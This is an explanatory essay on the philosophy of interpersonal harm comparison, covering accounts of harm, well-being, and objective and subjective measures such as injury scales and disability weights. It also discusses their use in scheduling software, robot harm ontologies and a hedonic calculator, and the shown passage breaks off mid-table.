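# Comparing harms to different people: subjective and objective measures, sensitivity, and what they mean for algorithms

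## What it means to say that one person is harmed more than another

An interpersonal comparison of harm is a judgement that one person's harm is greater than, less than or equal to another's. Doctors make these judgements when they decide who sees the surgeon first, and courts make them when they set damages. Software now makes some of these comparisons too, usually with numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether such numbers can mean the same thing for different people, and about what harm is.

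For example, a hospital scheduling system might have three possible schedules, A, B and C, for two patients. Each patient rates how much each schedule would harm them on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Ana's 8 is the highest number in the table. Does it stand for the largest harm?

### Four accounts of harm

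Harm is, roughly, a loss of well-being, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person who lives it, whatever that consists in. The loss is measured against a baseline, the state used for comparison. The main accounts of harm differ over which baseline to use.

Harm should be distinguished from the act of harming and from wronging. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, would separate the question of what makes the broken nose a harm to Bob from the question of what makes Ann the one who harmed him. Someone comparing harms to different patients needs to answer the first question. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, illustrate the distinction between harm and wronging with a company that lays off an employee, with good justification, after an automated system selects her. She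 may suffer a serious harm though nobody has wronged her. They also report that most articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm", and that those that do mostly borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to a person's interests.

Feinberg's view belongs to the counterfactual family, the most widely held of the four. In the standard version, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur (the one most similar to the actual world) than she is as a result of the event. Pitcovski (2022), who argues against the view in *Explaining Harm*, also describes how it measures harm: an event harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off overall without it. If her well-being is W with the event and would have been W′ without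 it, the harm is W′ − W.

The philosopher Ben Bradley challenges the counterfactual account with an example. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off had Batman not kept the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman has merely failed to do him a favour. Hanna accepts that this is a harm but thinks it is very small, and suspects that people resist the word because they reserve it for things that are wrong. He also accepts that the harm would be greater if Batman had kept a large sum of money instead, but adds that a large harm in this sense need not be one that anybody has a strong moral reason to avoid. This is awkward for anyone ranking harms, because a lost windfall could outrank a broken wrist on size alone.

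The counterfactual account has survived cases like Bradley's. In the abstract of a new paper, included in LSE's notice *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh calls counterfactual accounts dominant and says that objections from special cases have limited force.

On the temporal account, a person is harmed if she is worse off than she was before. Unruh suggests a rough measure of the harm: multiply the well-being lost by how long the loss lasts. Someone whose well-being drops from 100 to 50 for ten years suffers a harm of 500. Unruh calls this formula overly simple and uses it only to show that duration matters. The account cannot measure the harm to a patient who has had a painful condition since birth. She was never better off, so her harm comes out as zero, however bad the pain.

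On the non-comparative account, by contrast, a person suffers a harm if she is badly off, whatever her history. This account counts pain that a patient has had since birth as a harm. But a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug and loses a few points of it is not badly off by any ordinary standard, and most people would say that the drug had harmed her. Seana Shiffrin, who defends a non-comparative view, is willing to say that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars has suffered no harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds this strange and would call the loss a harm, though not a severe one. That seems more natural when comparing amounts of harm, since a ranking can include small harms.

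Unruh's own proposal combines the two, so that a person suffers a harm if and only if her well-being is below a fixed threshold or below a comparative baseline. In the version Unruh defends, the threshold is the neutral point between a life going well and a life going badly, and the baseline is the person's earlier well-being. The threshold clause covers the patient in lifelong pain, and the comparison with the past covers the professor. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object that this hybrid account fails to count death as a harm, because a dead person is in no pain and it is unclear whether she has any level of well-being that could be lower than it was. Unruh disputes the objection in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*.

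For Ana and Ben, it matters more that the hybrid account keeps losses and bad states separate. Unruh imagines a woman whose welfare has fallen from 15 to 5 and a man whose welfare has always been −5. If we add everything up, the woman's loss of 10 is offset by her remaining welfare of 5, which leaves a net harm of 5, the same as the man's. Unruh finds it very implausible that the two are equally harmed, and concludes that losses and bad states do not belong in one sum. The question of who is harmed more therefore has two answers, since the woman has lost more but the man is worse off. These comparisons need separate assumptions. Comparing losses requires unit comparability, and comparing how well off people are requires level comparability.

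In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg respond to all these counterexamples by giving up on the formula. They propose that for an event to harm someone just is for it to affect her well-being adversely, and they don't analyse "adversely affect" any further. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, but the gas has plainly affected him adversely, so on their account it harms him. That verdict is hard to dispute, but the account reaches it by leaving unanalysed the relation that would have to be measured, so it is of little use to a hospital that wants to know how much someone is harmed.

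### Why every account needs a theory of well-being

Only the counterfactual and temporal accounts offer anything like a formula, and even these don't produce a number without a definition of well-being. Each account uses a phrase such as "better off" or "badly off", which has to be defined. Suppose the professor is as cheerful after the drug as before. If well-being is pleasure, she has lost nothing. If intelligence is itself part of a good life, she has lost something. If well-being is getting what one wants, her loss depends on how much she cared about those points.

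In one of Unruh's cases, whether there is any harm at all depends on the theory of well-being. Cleo gives Dora a potion that will improve her athletic ability, and Eric gives her another that stops it from working. Some people hold that a talent for future excellence already makes a life go better. On their view, Dora gained something from Cleo's potion and lost it to Eric's. On other views, Eric only kept her from getting a benefit she did not yet have. The hybrid account and the facts about the potions are the same on both views.

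Many philosophers think a definition of harm is better if it presupposes no particular theory of well-being, so that people with different theories can all use it. Bradley calls this axiological neutrality. The counterfactual account's apparent neutrality is one of its main attractions, because disputes about well-being are old and show no sign of ending.

De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the neutrality is illusory. She starts from two kinds of case in which the counterfactual account disagrees with ordinary judgement. In Golf Clubs, Robin suffers a counterfactual loss when Batman keeps the clubs, but most people see no harm. She thinks this is because readers implicitly assume that Robin is doing fine. If Robin instead has clinical depression, his psychiatrist has suggested golf, and he cannot afford clubs, it becomes much more plausible that Batman harms him by keeping them,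 although on the counterfactual account Batman harms him in both versions.

The heart attack case poses the opposite problem. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The counterfactual loss is almost nothing, because he would have died anyway, yet his death looks like a grave harm. Here too the judgement depends on Batman's well-being, since death might not be a harm to him if he had been in agony and wanted to die. De Villiers-Botha concludes that people judge harm by what happens to someone's well-being, and that the counterfactual test is right only when it happens to agree with that judgement.

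A defender of the counterfactual account has a reasonable reply about the golf clubs: a depressed Robin would have gained more from them, so he loses more, and the judgement could depend on the size of the gap after all. This reply doesn't work for the heart attack, where the gap stays close to zero on almost any theory of well-being. But the heart attack shows at most that the account gives the wrong answer in that case, which is a different fault from a hidden dependence on one theory of well-being. De Villiers-Botha also grants that a defender could dismiss the intuitions as mistaken.

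A simpler version of the point survives these doubts: applying the counterfactual definition requires a theory of well-being, even though stating it does not. *Harm as negative prudential value* makes this claim about both the temporal and the counterfactual accounts, arguing that nobody can judge that a person is worse off without some view of what being worse off means. This version is enough for comparing two people. When the hospital asks for a number, Ana and Ben each have to decide what counts as being worse off, and Ana may have rated her pain while Ben rated the disruption to his plans.

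### Three ways in which harm can be relative

People often say that harm is relative, and they can mean at least three things by it, with quite different consequences for a comparison.

They may mean that the amount depends on the baseline. Unruh describes a Freddie whose well-being is 100 until Ginger gives him a potion, after which it drops to 1 and stays there. It would have dropped to 1 without the potion anyway. Freddie loses 99 units compared with his past well-being, but nothing compared with what would have happened without the potion. Neither figure depends on Freddie's opinion. Ana's 0 for schedule C is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that C leaves her no worse off than she is today, or no worse off than under the best schedule on offer. Formal definitions of harm for machines, such as the one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, have to specify the baseline by fixing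 a value for it, called the default utility.

Or they may mean that harm depends on a person's constitution, the kind of body and mind she has. A peanut can be dangerous to a child with an allergy and harmless to other children. *Harm as negative prudential value* applies the idea across species, noting that a slug can be harmed by injury, hunger or death but presumably not by an insult. Rabenberg considers how it might apply between people. Each component of well-being could have a threshold below which a person counts as badly off, and the threshold for autonomy, for example, might differ from person to person. The components themselves might differ too. Harm that depends on a person's constitution is still not a matter of opinion, because a child has a peanut allergy whether or not she believes it, and a doctor can find it.

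A measure of harm can go further and depend on the person's own experience or judgement. *Harm as negative prudential value* defines a harm, at least to begin with, as something that is bad for a person from her own perspective. On this view, a smoker who knows the risks and still values smoking is not harmed by it, even if it is bad for him by an objective standard. A vegan who enjoys a meal without knowing that it contains animal products is harmed, because she would disvalue the meal if she knew. The meal harms her by her own standards even though she experiences it as pleasant. "Subjective harm" is therefore ambiguous between experience and judgement, and a questionnaire item on how much a schedule would harm you does not specify which is meant.

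Feinberg's talk of interests also shows the risks of relying on the person's own view. Diberardino and colleagues point out that people can have a stake in things that others find unreasonable, and that someone who has adapted to bad conditions may not feel set back when any reasonable observer would say that she was. *Harm as negative prudential value* tries to address the second problem by counting what a person, given her constitution, would disvalue if she knew the facts and could judge them. This reintroduces much that an outside observer could investigate, and it makes constitution and perspective harder to separate in practice than in theory.

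### What Ana's 8 could stand for

The word "sensitive" is similarly ambiguous. When people say that Ana is more sensitive than Ben, they may be talking about her body, her experience or how she answers questions.

Susceptibility is a tendency to be injured more than others by the same event. For example, a fair-skinned person tends to burn more than a darker-skinned friend after the same hour in the sun.

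Felt sensitivity is a tendency to have a worse experience than others from the same injury. If two people sprain an ankle equally badly, one may forget it by the evening while the other lies awake in pain. The difference can also arise without bodily damage. *Harm as negative prudential value* gives the example of being made to step outside, which is harmless to most people but distressing to someone with agoraphobia.

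Scale use is how a person turns an experience into a number or a word. Suppose two colleagues have equally bad headaches. One rates hers 7 because she takes 10 to mean the worst headache she has ever had, while the other answers 3 because he or she takes 10 to mean the worst pain a human could endure.

Suppose now that schedule A postpones both patients' treatment by two weeks, and that Ana rates this 8 and Ben rates it 3. Perhaps Ana's illness progresses quickly, so the delay does lasting damage to her joints and hardly any to Ben's, which would be a difference in susceptibility. Perhaps the delay does the same damage to both, but Ana is in much more pain from it, which would be a difference in felt sensitivity. Or perhaps the damage and pain are the same for both, and Ana simply tends to give high numbers.

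If the difference is in susceptibility, a doctor who had never seen the ratings could still discover that the delay is worse for Ana. If it is in felt sensitivity, the doctor would find equal joint damage, and whether Ana is harmed more would depend on whether pain is part of what makes a life go badly. If only scale use differs, the harms are equal, and a system that treated 8 as more harm than 3 would be mistaking a difference in how people use numbers for a difference in harm. The same row in the table could also come from a mix of these differences, which can even cancel out. For example, if Ana is highly susceptible but reluctant to give high numbers, her 8 understates the harm.

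## The case for measuring harm objectively

To measure harm objectively, a doctor would look at what two weeks without treatment does to each patient's joints, instead of relying on the numbers they wrote down, Ana's 8 and Ben's 3. If Ana permanently loses some of her grip and Ben recovers fully, the delay harms Ana more by this measure. In its strongest form, the view is that harm is damage to a person's interests, functions or capabilities that other people can verify. Functions are what a body and mind do, such as gripping or remembering. Capabilities are what a person is able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in social life.

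### Interests and lists

The usual starting point is that harm is a setback to interests. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, says that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests are interests in what people need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money to live on. Ulterior interests are interests in the goals themselves, such as writing a book or raising a family.

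Welfare interests suit an objective measure best, because some of them don't depend on what the person wants. Someone who doesn't care about her health still has an interest in it. A novelist, by contrast, has an interest in finishing her novel only because she wants to finish it. Feinberg's account is therefore only partly objective.

Wanting something is not enough to create even an ulterior interest. A football fan with no money on the match may badly want his team to win, but Feinberg thinks few such fans have a real stake in the result. He holds that a want creates an interest only if it is stable and deep-rooted, and if the person can reasonably hope to fulfil it and can act to help fulfil it. He also distinguishes disappointment at a loss from a "loss" that consists only of disappointment. If Ben rated a schedule 5 merely because he had been looking forward to an earlier date, his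 5 would not represent a harm in this sense. The philosopher Stephen McLeod similarly uses a distinction between needs and attitudes to separate conduct that harms people from conduct that merely affects them negatively.

Harm can also occur without any bad experience. Feinberg imagines a man in the prime of life, with many projects under way and nobody close enough to mourn him. An unseen gunman shoots him in the back of the head, and he dies instantly without knowing he was in danger. He had no bad experience to report, yet the killer has defeated almost all of his interests. Feinberg admits that it is awkward to call death a harm when nobody is left to be in a harmed condition. He suggests that the killer directly harms the man's interests, and harms the man only as their owner.

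Objective-list theories of well-being go further and hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists usually include health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, and a harm is a loss of something on the list. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, calls these "substantive good" theories and gives examples that count against their rivals. A man might be happy only because he doesn't realise that his seemingly devoted friends are deceiving him. His life seems worse for him than an equally happy life with real friends, so how a life feels can't be all that matters. Desires aren't a good guide either. Someone may want a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, but his life goes no better if it does, unless perhaps he is an astronomer whose life's work depends on it.

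Philosophers dispute how long the list should be. Some include good character. The Stoic Epictetus thought there was no need to punish a depraved man, since being depraved was punishment enough. Feinberg disagrees. Most people would not trade places with a contented scoundrel, but he thinks this is because they already want to be good, and that a scoundrel without that desire loses nothing by his vices. The dispute matters little for comparing injuries, since nearly everyone includes health on the list.

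Even health raises a difficulty for objective measures. Scanlon considers someone who has a diseased organ but dies in an accident before the disease has affected her experience or her aims. He finds it unclear whether the disease made her life any worse. If it didn't, then tissue damage harms a person only by affecting the rest of her life, and lost functions would be a better objective measure of harm than lesions.

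The word "objective" is a little misleading here. Scanlon counts any theory that denies that desires are the only standard as a substantive good theory, even one on which only experience matters. Pain could then be an objective harm even though nobody else can observe it. Requiring that other people be able to verify a harm is a further condition that needs its own defence.

### Urgent claims and strong preferences

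The best-known argument against ranking people by their preferences is about urgency, the strength of a person's claim on other people's help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's preference for the monument does not mean that his claim on others for help building it is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

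Suppose a charity can help either this man or a hungry neighbour, and asks both how much a refusal would harm them. He writes 9 and she writes 7. A charity that followed the numbers would pay for the monument, which seems wrong even if both answered honestly. Thomas Nagel similarly argues that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether the stranger reaches the top of Kilimanjaro, even if he wants that more than he wants relief from the headache.

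The man's friends care about him, so it seems right that they should care about what matters to him, and paternalistic if they don't. But the example concerns what he can ask of people in general, and the charge of paternalism is much weaker there.

Scanlon says that people do seem to rely on objective standards, but that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, someone put food on the list of important goods because hunger seems urgent, and then defended the urgency of hunger by pointing to the list.

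Someone could also accept that the man loses more, by his own standards, than his neighbour does, and still think the neighbour has the stronger claim to help. The argument would then support an objective standard for deciding whom to help, but leave open what makes one harm larger than another. A hospital may only need to know whose claim is stronger, but then it shouldn't describe its list as a ranking of harms.

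### Checking, exaggeration and equal treatment

One practical argument for an objective measure, which doesn't depend on the monument example, is that other people can check it. If the hospital puts Ana first and Ben appeals, a second doctor can test her grip and look at the scans, but nobody can check her own rating of 8 in the same way. This matters for any system whose decisions people may want to challenge. An auditor can also go back to the same records years later.

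A measure that is easy to check may miss what matters. X-rays of a knee, for example, explain only part of the pain that patients report. Most lists of what makes a life go badly include pain, so an objective measure that left it out would miss a harm that its own defenders recognise. They can capture some of it through outward signs, such as how far a patient walks or how often she wakes at night, though these signs are imperfect.

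Another argument is that objective findings are harder to exaggerate. Suppose the patient with the higher rating always gets the earlier appointment. Ana can easily move up the list by writing 10, and so can Ben. If both do it, the ratings no longer distinguish them, and if only Ben does, Ana gets the later appointment because she was honest. A patient can't inflate a fracture like this. Her doctor might overstate it, but a hospital can audit doctors more easily than it can check how much pain a patient feels. Objective findings also help a stoical patient, who doesn't lose her place by playing down her injury.

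Both arguments are about how to measure harm. They would be just as strong if harm were nothing but bad experience, because an official might still prefer a rough public measure to an accurate one that people could manipulate.

A more fundamental argument for objective measures is that they treat people equally. If two people break the same bone in the same way, they get the same score, whether they are rich or poor, articulate or shy. An injury scale also scores only the injured body, so an injury doesn't count for more because other people love the victim. Feinberg holds that whoever maims a child also harms the parents who love the child. Adding up all such harms would mean ranking an injury to a popular person above the same injury to a lonely one.

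How equally an objective measure treats people depends on what counts as the same injury. A broken wrist at 20 and a broken wrist at 85 may look alike on the day and have very different effects a year later. A defender can say that injuries are the same when they cause the same loss of function, and that the older patient has lost more. She can't say this about two people who recover equally well when one of them was in far more pain. Their scores are equal because whoever designed the measure chose to leave out how much pain each person feels, and someone who thinks pain is part of the harm will see this as unequal treatment.

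### How injury scales and disability weights are made

The Abbreviated Injury Scale, maintained by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, is a standard way of grading physical injuries. Coders read a patient's medical record, look up each injury in a dictionary and note its severity, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal, which at present means untreatable). A broken finger scores 1 and a broken thigh bone scores 3. The score depends only on the injury, so it is the same for a patient of 20 as for a patient of 85. Some planning software for self-driving cars relies on injury estimates of this general kind.

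The grades are an order and nothing more. An injury of grade 4 is worse than one of grade 2, but it isn't twice as bad. Doctors who want one number for a patient with several injuries often use the Injury Severity Score. They take the highest grade in each of the three worst-injured regions of the body, square the three grades and add them:

ISS = a² + b² + c²

Grades of 4, 3 and 1 are squared and added to give 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. A patient with a single critical injury of grade 5 scores 25, while a patient with serious injuries of grade 3 in three body regions scores 27 and ranks as more badly injured. Susan Baker and her colleagues proposed the formula in 1974 because adding the squares matched their patients' death rates better than adding the grades themselves.

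Human judgement comes in at several points. Experts set the grades by consensus and give most weight to the threat to life. An injury that costs someone the sight of one eye therefore usually scores lower than a broken thigh bone. That ranking makes sense for a trauma team, but it seems odd if the aim is to measure how much a life has been damaged. Squaring the grades is also a judgement, because it treats them as amounts when they only express an order.

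Disability weights come closer to measuring how much a person loses from an injury. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people worldwide lose to each disease and injury, gives every health state a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state equivalent to death. Multiplying the weight by the time a person spends in the state gives the healthy time lost.

| Health state | Weight | Healthy time lost in ten years |
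|---|---|---|
| Loss of one or more fingers, but not the thumb | 0.005 | 18 days |
| Loss of a thumb | 0.011 | 40 days |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 1.9 years |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 6.6 years |

A team under Joshua Salomon published these weights in 2015, and later rounds of the study have largely kept them. The team combined answers from about 60,000 people, collected through surveys in nine countries and an open online survey. Most questions described two imaginary people in everyday language, each with a different health problem, and asked which of them was healthier. The more evenly the answers split, the closer the two problems probably are in severity. A statistical model turned these splits into distances.

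Distances alone don't show how far a state is from death, so some respondents also compared two health programmes, and their answers fixed the ends of the scale. One programme saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other saved a larger number from a lifelong, non-fatal condition.

The weights are objective only in the sense that Ana's weight doesn't depend on what Ana says. It depends on what thousands of strangers said about a short description of her condition. In the 1990s the study relied on panels of health professionals instead, and blindness had a weight of about 0.6, three times what it has now. The wording of the description also matters. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the study's 2010 round, which rose to 0.215 after the researchers rewrote the description. Most respondents also had to imagine the conditions they compared, and people who live with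 a disability often rate it as less bad than outsiders do.

Salomon's team asked who was healthier, a narrower question than whose life was going better. A disability weight therefore measures the amount of harm only if health stands in for everything else the injury affects.

### Harm ontologies for robots

A robot that must avoid harming people needs to recognise a harm before it happens, when there is no injury to grade. Ariel Greenberg's *Deciding Machines* (2020) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. To follow even this rule, a robot would have to recognise what a human being is, how one gets injured and what is likely to cause the injury. Ordinary image-labelling software does not address these questions, so it can label a knife and a child in the same picture without connecting the two.

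A harm ontology is a catalogue that makes such connections explicit. It lists kinds of harm and the features of objects and people that a machine can use to predict them. In one design for healthcare robots, the catalogue is a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The robot infers danger by combining an attribute of an object with a vulnerability of a person, so it treats no object as dangerous in itself.

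Suppose a household robot detects a marble on the kitchen floor near a toddler and her grandfather. Its camera software identifies the marble as small, hard and round, and identifies the two people and what makes each of them vulnerable. The toddler puts things in her mouth and has a narrow airway, and a graph links these facts and the marble's size to a risk of choking. The grandfather is unsteady on his feet, and the graph links this and the marble's roundness to a risk of falling. A healthy adult who walks in has neither vulnerability, so the graph doesn't link the marble to either risk for her.

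An objective measure of harm can take account of how susceptible each person is. The marble in the kitchen could harm different people in different ways, and an outsider could check every step of that reasoning without relying on anyone's ratings.

Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose a way to find the facts that such a catalogue should contain. They start from what they call thick harm verbs, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe how something happens and also convey that it is bad. Human analysts, with help from a language model, break each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions it implies. For "poison", an analyst might list a toxic substance, a way into the body, a sufficient dose and a living thing that the substance can damage, and a machine could then look for these.

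This approach also involves judgement, because the evaluation in a thick verb comes from the people who speak the language. Analysts could easily miss harms that have no vivid verb. Context matters too. A surgeon's incision would be a wound in any other setting, so a surgical robot must distinguish an acceptable planned cut from a nicked artery. The healthcare design also aims to cover emotional harm and harm to dignity. Older patients can become attached to robotic pets, and a camera can't directly detect how losing one would affect them.

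An ontology also doesn't rank harms. It links the marble to choking and to falling, but doesn't show which is worse or by how much. To compare them, the robot needs the probability and severity of each, and the severities have to come from something like an injury scale.

### The pianist's hand

A concert pianist and an office manager each lose the ring finger of the left hand in a car door. The injuries are the same, so both get the same disability weight, 0.005. But the manager is back at work within weeks, while the pianist's career is over, so it is hard to believe that the accident harmed them equally.

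The simplest reply is that the list was too short. The pianist has lost a livelihood and a skill that took her decades to acquire, and other people can verify both by looking at her concert bookings and income before and after the accident. Courts consider such evidence when they award lost earnings. A harm ontology could handle her like the toddler, by recording as a vulnerability that she earns her living with her fingers. On this reply, we can judge objectively that equal injuries caused unequal harms.

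This works less well for an amateur who has never earned money from the piano but has built her life around it, because her loss depends on what she cares about. Scanlon's account of well-being can include that loss. He thinks a person's life goes better when she succeeds in her rational aims, meaning those she has no good reason to give up. People have different aims, so the same finger can matter more to one person than to another. He adds that large aims, such as a career or a religious commitment, matter far more than passing ones, such as showing a child an unusual bird on holiday. An observer can learn a good deal about someone's large aims from how she has spent her time.

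The amount of harm now depends partly on the person's own aims, which defenders of an objective measure wanted to avoid. The measure is still partly objective, because other people can investigate those aims and a sudden whim doesn't count. This is probably a good compromise with the subjective view.

A defender who dislikes the compromise can say that a public measure was never meant to capture everything. Scanlon's examples from political philosophy are John Rawls's primary goods, such as income and liberties, and Amartya Sen's capabilities. Two people can score the same on either measure even if one has a much happier and more successful life, because these measures deliberately cover only what basic social institutions have a responsibility to provide. A hospital could similarly say that its job is to repair hands, whatever their owners do with them. That position is coherent, but it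 gives up the view that the accident harmed the pianist and the manager equally, and holds only that they have an equal claim on the hospital's surgeons.

### Who writes the list

The values of the people who design an objective measure of harm always affect what it counts. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list 66 kinds of harm, from bodily injury to the loss of financial privacy, and concede that any such list contains value judgements about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. They try to make theirs less arbitrary by comparing it with eleven ethical theories. They coded ten of the theories as directly condemning physical harm to people, but only five as directly condemning financial or occupational harm, with the other six condemning it conditionally.

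Relying on agreement between eleven theories gives some protection against one author's prejudices, but somebody still had to choose the theories and decide what each implies. Agreement also doesn't measure severity, because all eleven theories could imply that a stubbed toe is bad even though it isn't a serious harm.

A better reply is that subjective measures also depend on their designers' choices. Somebody decided to ask Ana how much each schedule would "harm" her, and a different word might have produced a different number. People who design an objective scale at least publish their choices, so others can criticize them, and published numbers can change, as the weight for hearing loss did. Other people can also help design the scale. Nurses know about hazards on a ward that an engineer would miss, and a legislature can debate trade-offs that no programmer has the authority to settle.

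The items on an objective list of well-being are easier to defend than the weights assigned to them. Scanlon thinks that a person's well-being certainly increases if one element improves while the others stay the same. But he doubts that any general theory will show how much enjoyment should count against success in one's aims, because the answer depends on the person's goals and circumstances. An objective ranking therefore needs no weights if Ana loses more than Ben on every item, but someone has to choose weights if she loses her ability to grip and he loses his job.

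## The case for measuring harm by the person's own experience or preferences

If Ana loses grip strength and Ben loses his job, the hospital could ask each of them how bad the loss is instead of choosing the weights itself. On a subjective measure, how bad Ana's loss is depends on her own experience or preferences. The state of her joints matters only because it affects how she feels or whether she gets what she wants.

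Subjective measures come in two versions. The experiential version measures a harm to Ana by the pain and distress she goes through and the enjoyment she misses. The preference version measures it by how strongly she wants to avoid it, whether or not she would feel anything.

The philosopher James Griffin uses the example of Sigmund Freud, who, dying of cancer, refused any drug stronger than aspirin because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A nurse who secretly gave him morphine would have reduced the harm he was suffering if harm is measured by experience, but would have harmed him if it is measured by preferences.

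### What pain feels like and what people want to avoid

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives the classic statement of the experiential version. Bentham says the value of a pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act also has to consider what the pain is likely to lead to. If two weeks of pain would cost Ana her sleep, and the lost sleep would bring more pain, the delay harms her more than the two weeks of pain alone. Bentham weighs each person's pleasures against their pains and then adds up the results for everyone. He didn't expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement, but he thought a judgement would be more exact the closer it came to this.

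Intensity is the hardest of these to find out. Bentham points out that the price of land depends on how long the buyer will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. Nobody considers how intense his pleasure in it will be, because that depends on what he does with the land. A hospital can similarly estimate from its records how long Ana's pain will last and how likely it is, but it has to ask her how bad the pain is. Bentham also knew that people differ in how strongly they feel pleasure and pain, and he gave a chapter to the circumstances that influence this "sensibility".

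Later hedonists kept the basic idea. Rosenqvist's *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a theory on which an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much pleasure minus pain as any alternative. Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* argues, in reply to people who think ethics is only a matter of opinion, that pain is bad in itself and not just because of what it leads to. A hedonist can therefore call harm subjective, because it consists in experience, and still hold that there is a fact about how much harm Ana suffers. Ana could even be wrong about it, for example if she misremembers last week's pain.

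Hedonists disagree about whether a pain is bad because of the sensation itself or because the person minds it. Some patients on morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The drug has done little for them unless the bad part is minding the pain, and in that case the experiential version already contains something like a preference. Many hedonists accept this, and count an experience as unpleasant only if the person dislikes it while it is happening. Their account still leaves out Freud's wish to think clearly, because that wish wasn't about how his experience felt.

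On the preference version, the size of a harm depends on how strongly the person wants to avoid it. One way to measure this is to ask what she would give up to avoid it. If Ana would give up a holiday to avoid the delay but only an afternoon to avoid a change of doctor, the delay is the larger harm to her. This method is much less useful for comparing Ana's harms with Ben's, because a holiday may matter more to one of them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* leans towards the preference view, with preferences idealised in some way, but leaves open how to assess their relative strengths. It also considers preferences against suffering that seem infinitely strong. If a machine simply added preferences up, one of these would outweigh any number of ordinary ones.

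### Why a loss has to matter to someone

The same argument supports both versions. Suppose an accident leaves Ben unable to learn chess. He has never played and never wanted to, he feels no worse, and he wouldn't care if a doctor told him. It is hard to see how this loss can be bad for Ben if it doesn't matter to him, yet someone who puts knowledge and achievement on an objective list may have to call it a harm. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good must be something that could engage him, at least if he were rational and aware of the facts, and that any other conception of it would be intolerably alienated.

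The argument is plausible only if "in any way" is read broadly. A baby with a brain injury has no opinion about it, but the injury will affect almost everything she later feels and wants. A hedonist can also say that Feinberg's man, killed instantly by an unseen gunman, loses all the pleasure he would have had, if harm is measured against the life he would otherwise have led.

Defenders of objective measures could accept the argument and still keep their measures, because it shows at most that a loss must matter to someone to be a harm. The size of the harm might depend on something else, just as a debt must belong to somebody but isn't larger because the debtor worries about it. The case for a subjective measure also requires the claim that a loss is a larger harm the more it matters to the person. This seems right for pain and for the amateur pianist whose life revolves around the piano,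 but it is less obvious for Scanlon's man with the monument.

### Harm as a clash with the will

Seana Shiffrin (2012) connects harm to what a person wants without treating every frustrated preference as a harm. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, she holds that a harm is a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that it conflicts severely with her will, or creates a severe gap between her will and her life. Pain is a clear case because it intrudes on a person's mind whether she wants it or not. So is a broken leg, because it stops her from doing what she has decided to do.

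Many preferences can go unfulfilled without making a person's life foreign to her in this way. A chess player who loses a final may be very disappointed, but she chose to compete and knew she could lose. Shiffrin is tempted to say that this kind of failure is no harm at all. But if nearly everything a person wants is frustrated, her life can become something she endures and watches from within. A severe loss can also count as a harm if it puts someone, such as the concert pianist, in circumstances that are foreign to her, given how she sees herself and what she has invested in her present life.

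Rabenberg raises several counterexamples. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and heals it before you wake, they seem to have harmed you, though nothing opposed your will. A defender can reply that you would have objected if you could, but a broken arm also harms a man too depressed to have even hypothetical wishes. Conversely, a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud opposes the child's will without harming her.

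The case of the child is the least troubling for Shiffrin, because she requires a severe clash and a few minutes' frustration hardly qualifies. The depressed man is a more serious problem. Her account also has no units for comparing harms to two people. She says her argument needs only rough comparisons, such as between a minor benefit and a minor harm, and finds the idea of comparably sized benefits and harms "more than a little obscure".

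### Jeremy, a program for adding up pleasure

Someone has tried to turn Bentham's procedure into software. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a program called Jeremy, which advises a user on which of several actions is right. For each action and each person it affects, the user chooses one of five descriptions, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says whether the effect is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The program turns the descriptions into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results:

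Net pleasure of an action = sum over everyone affected of (pleasure × likelihood)

The hospital could use it to compare the three schedules for Ana and Ben.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 |
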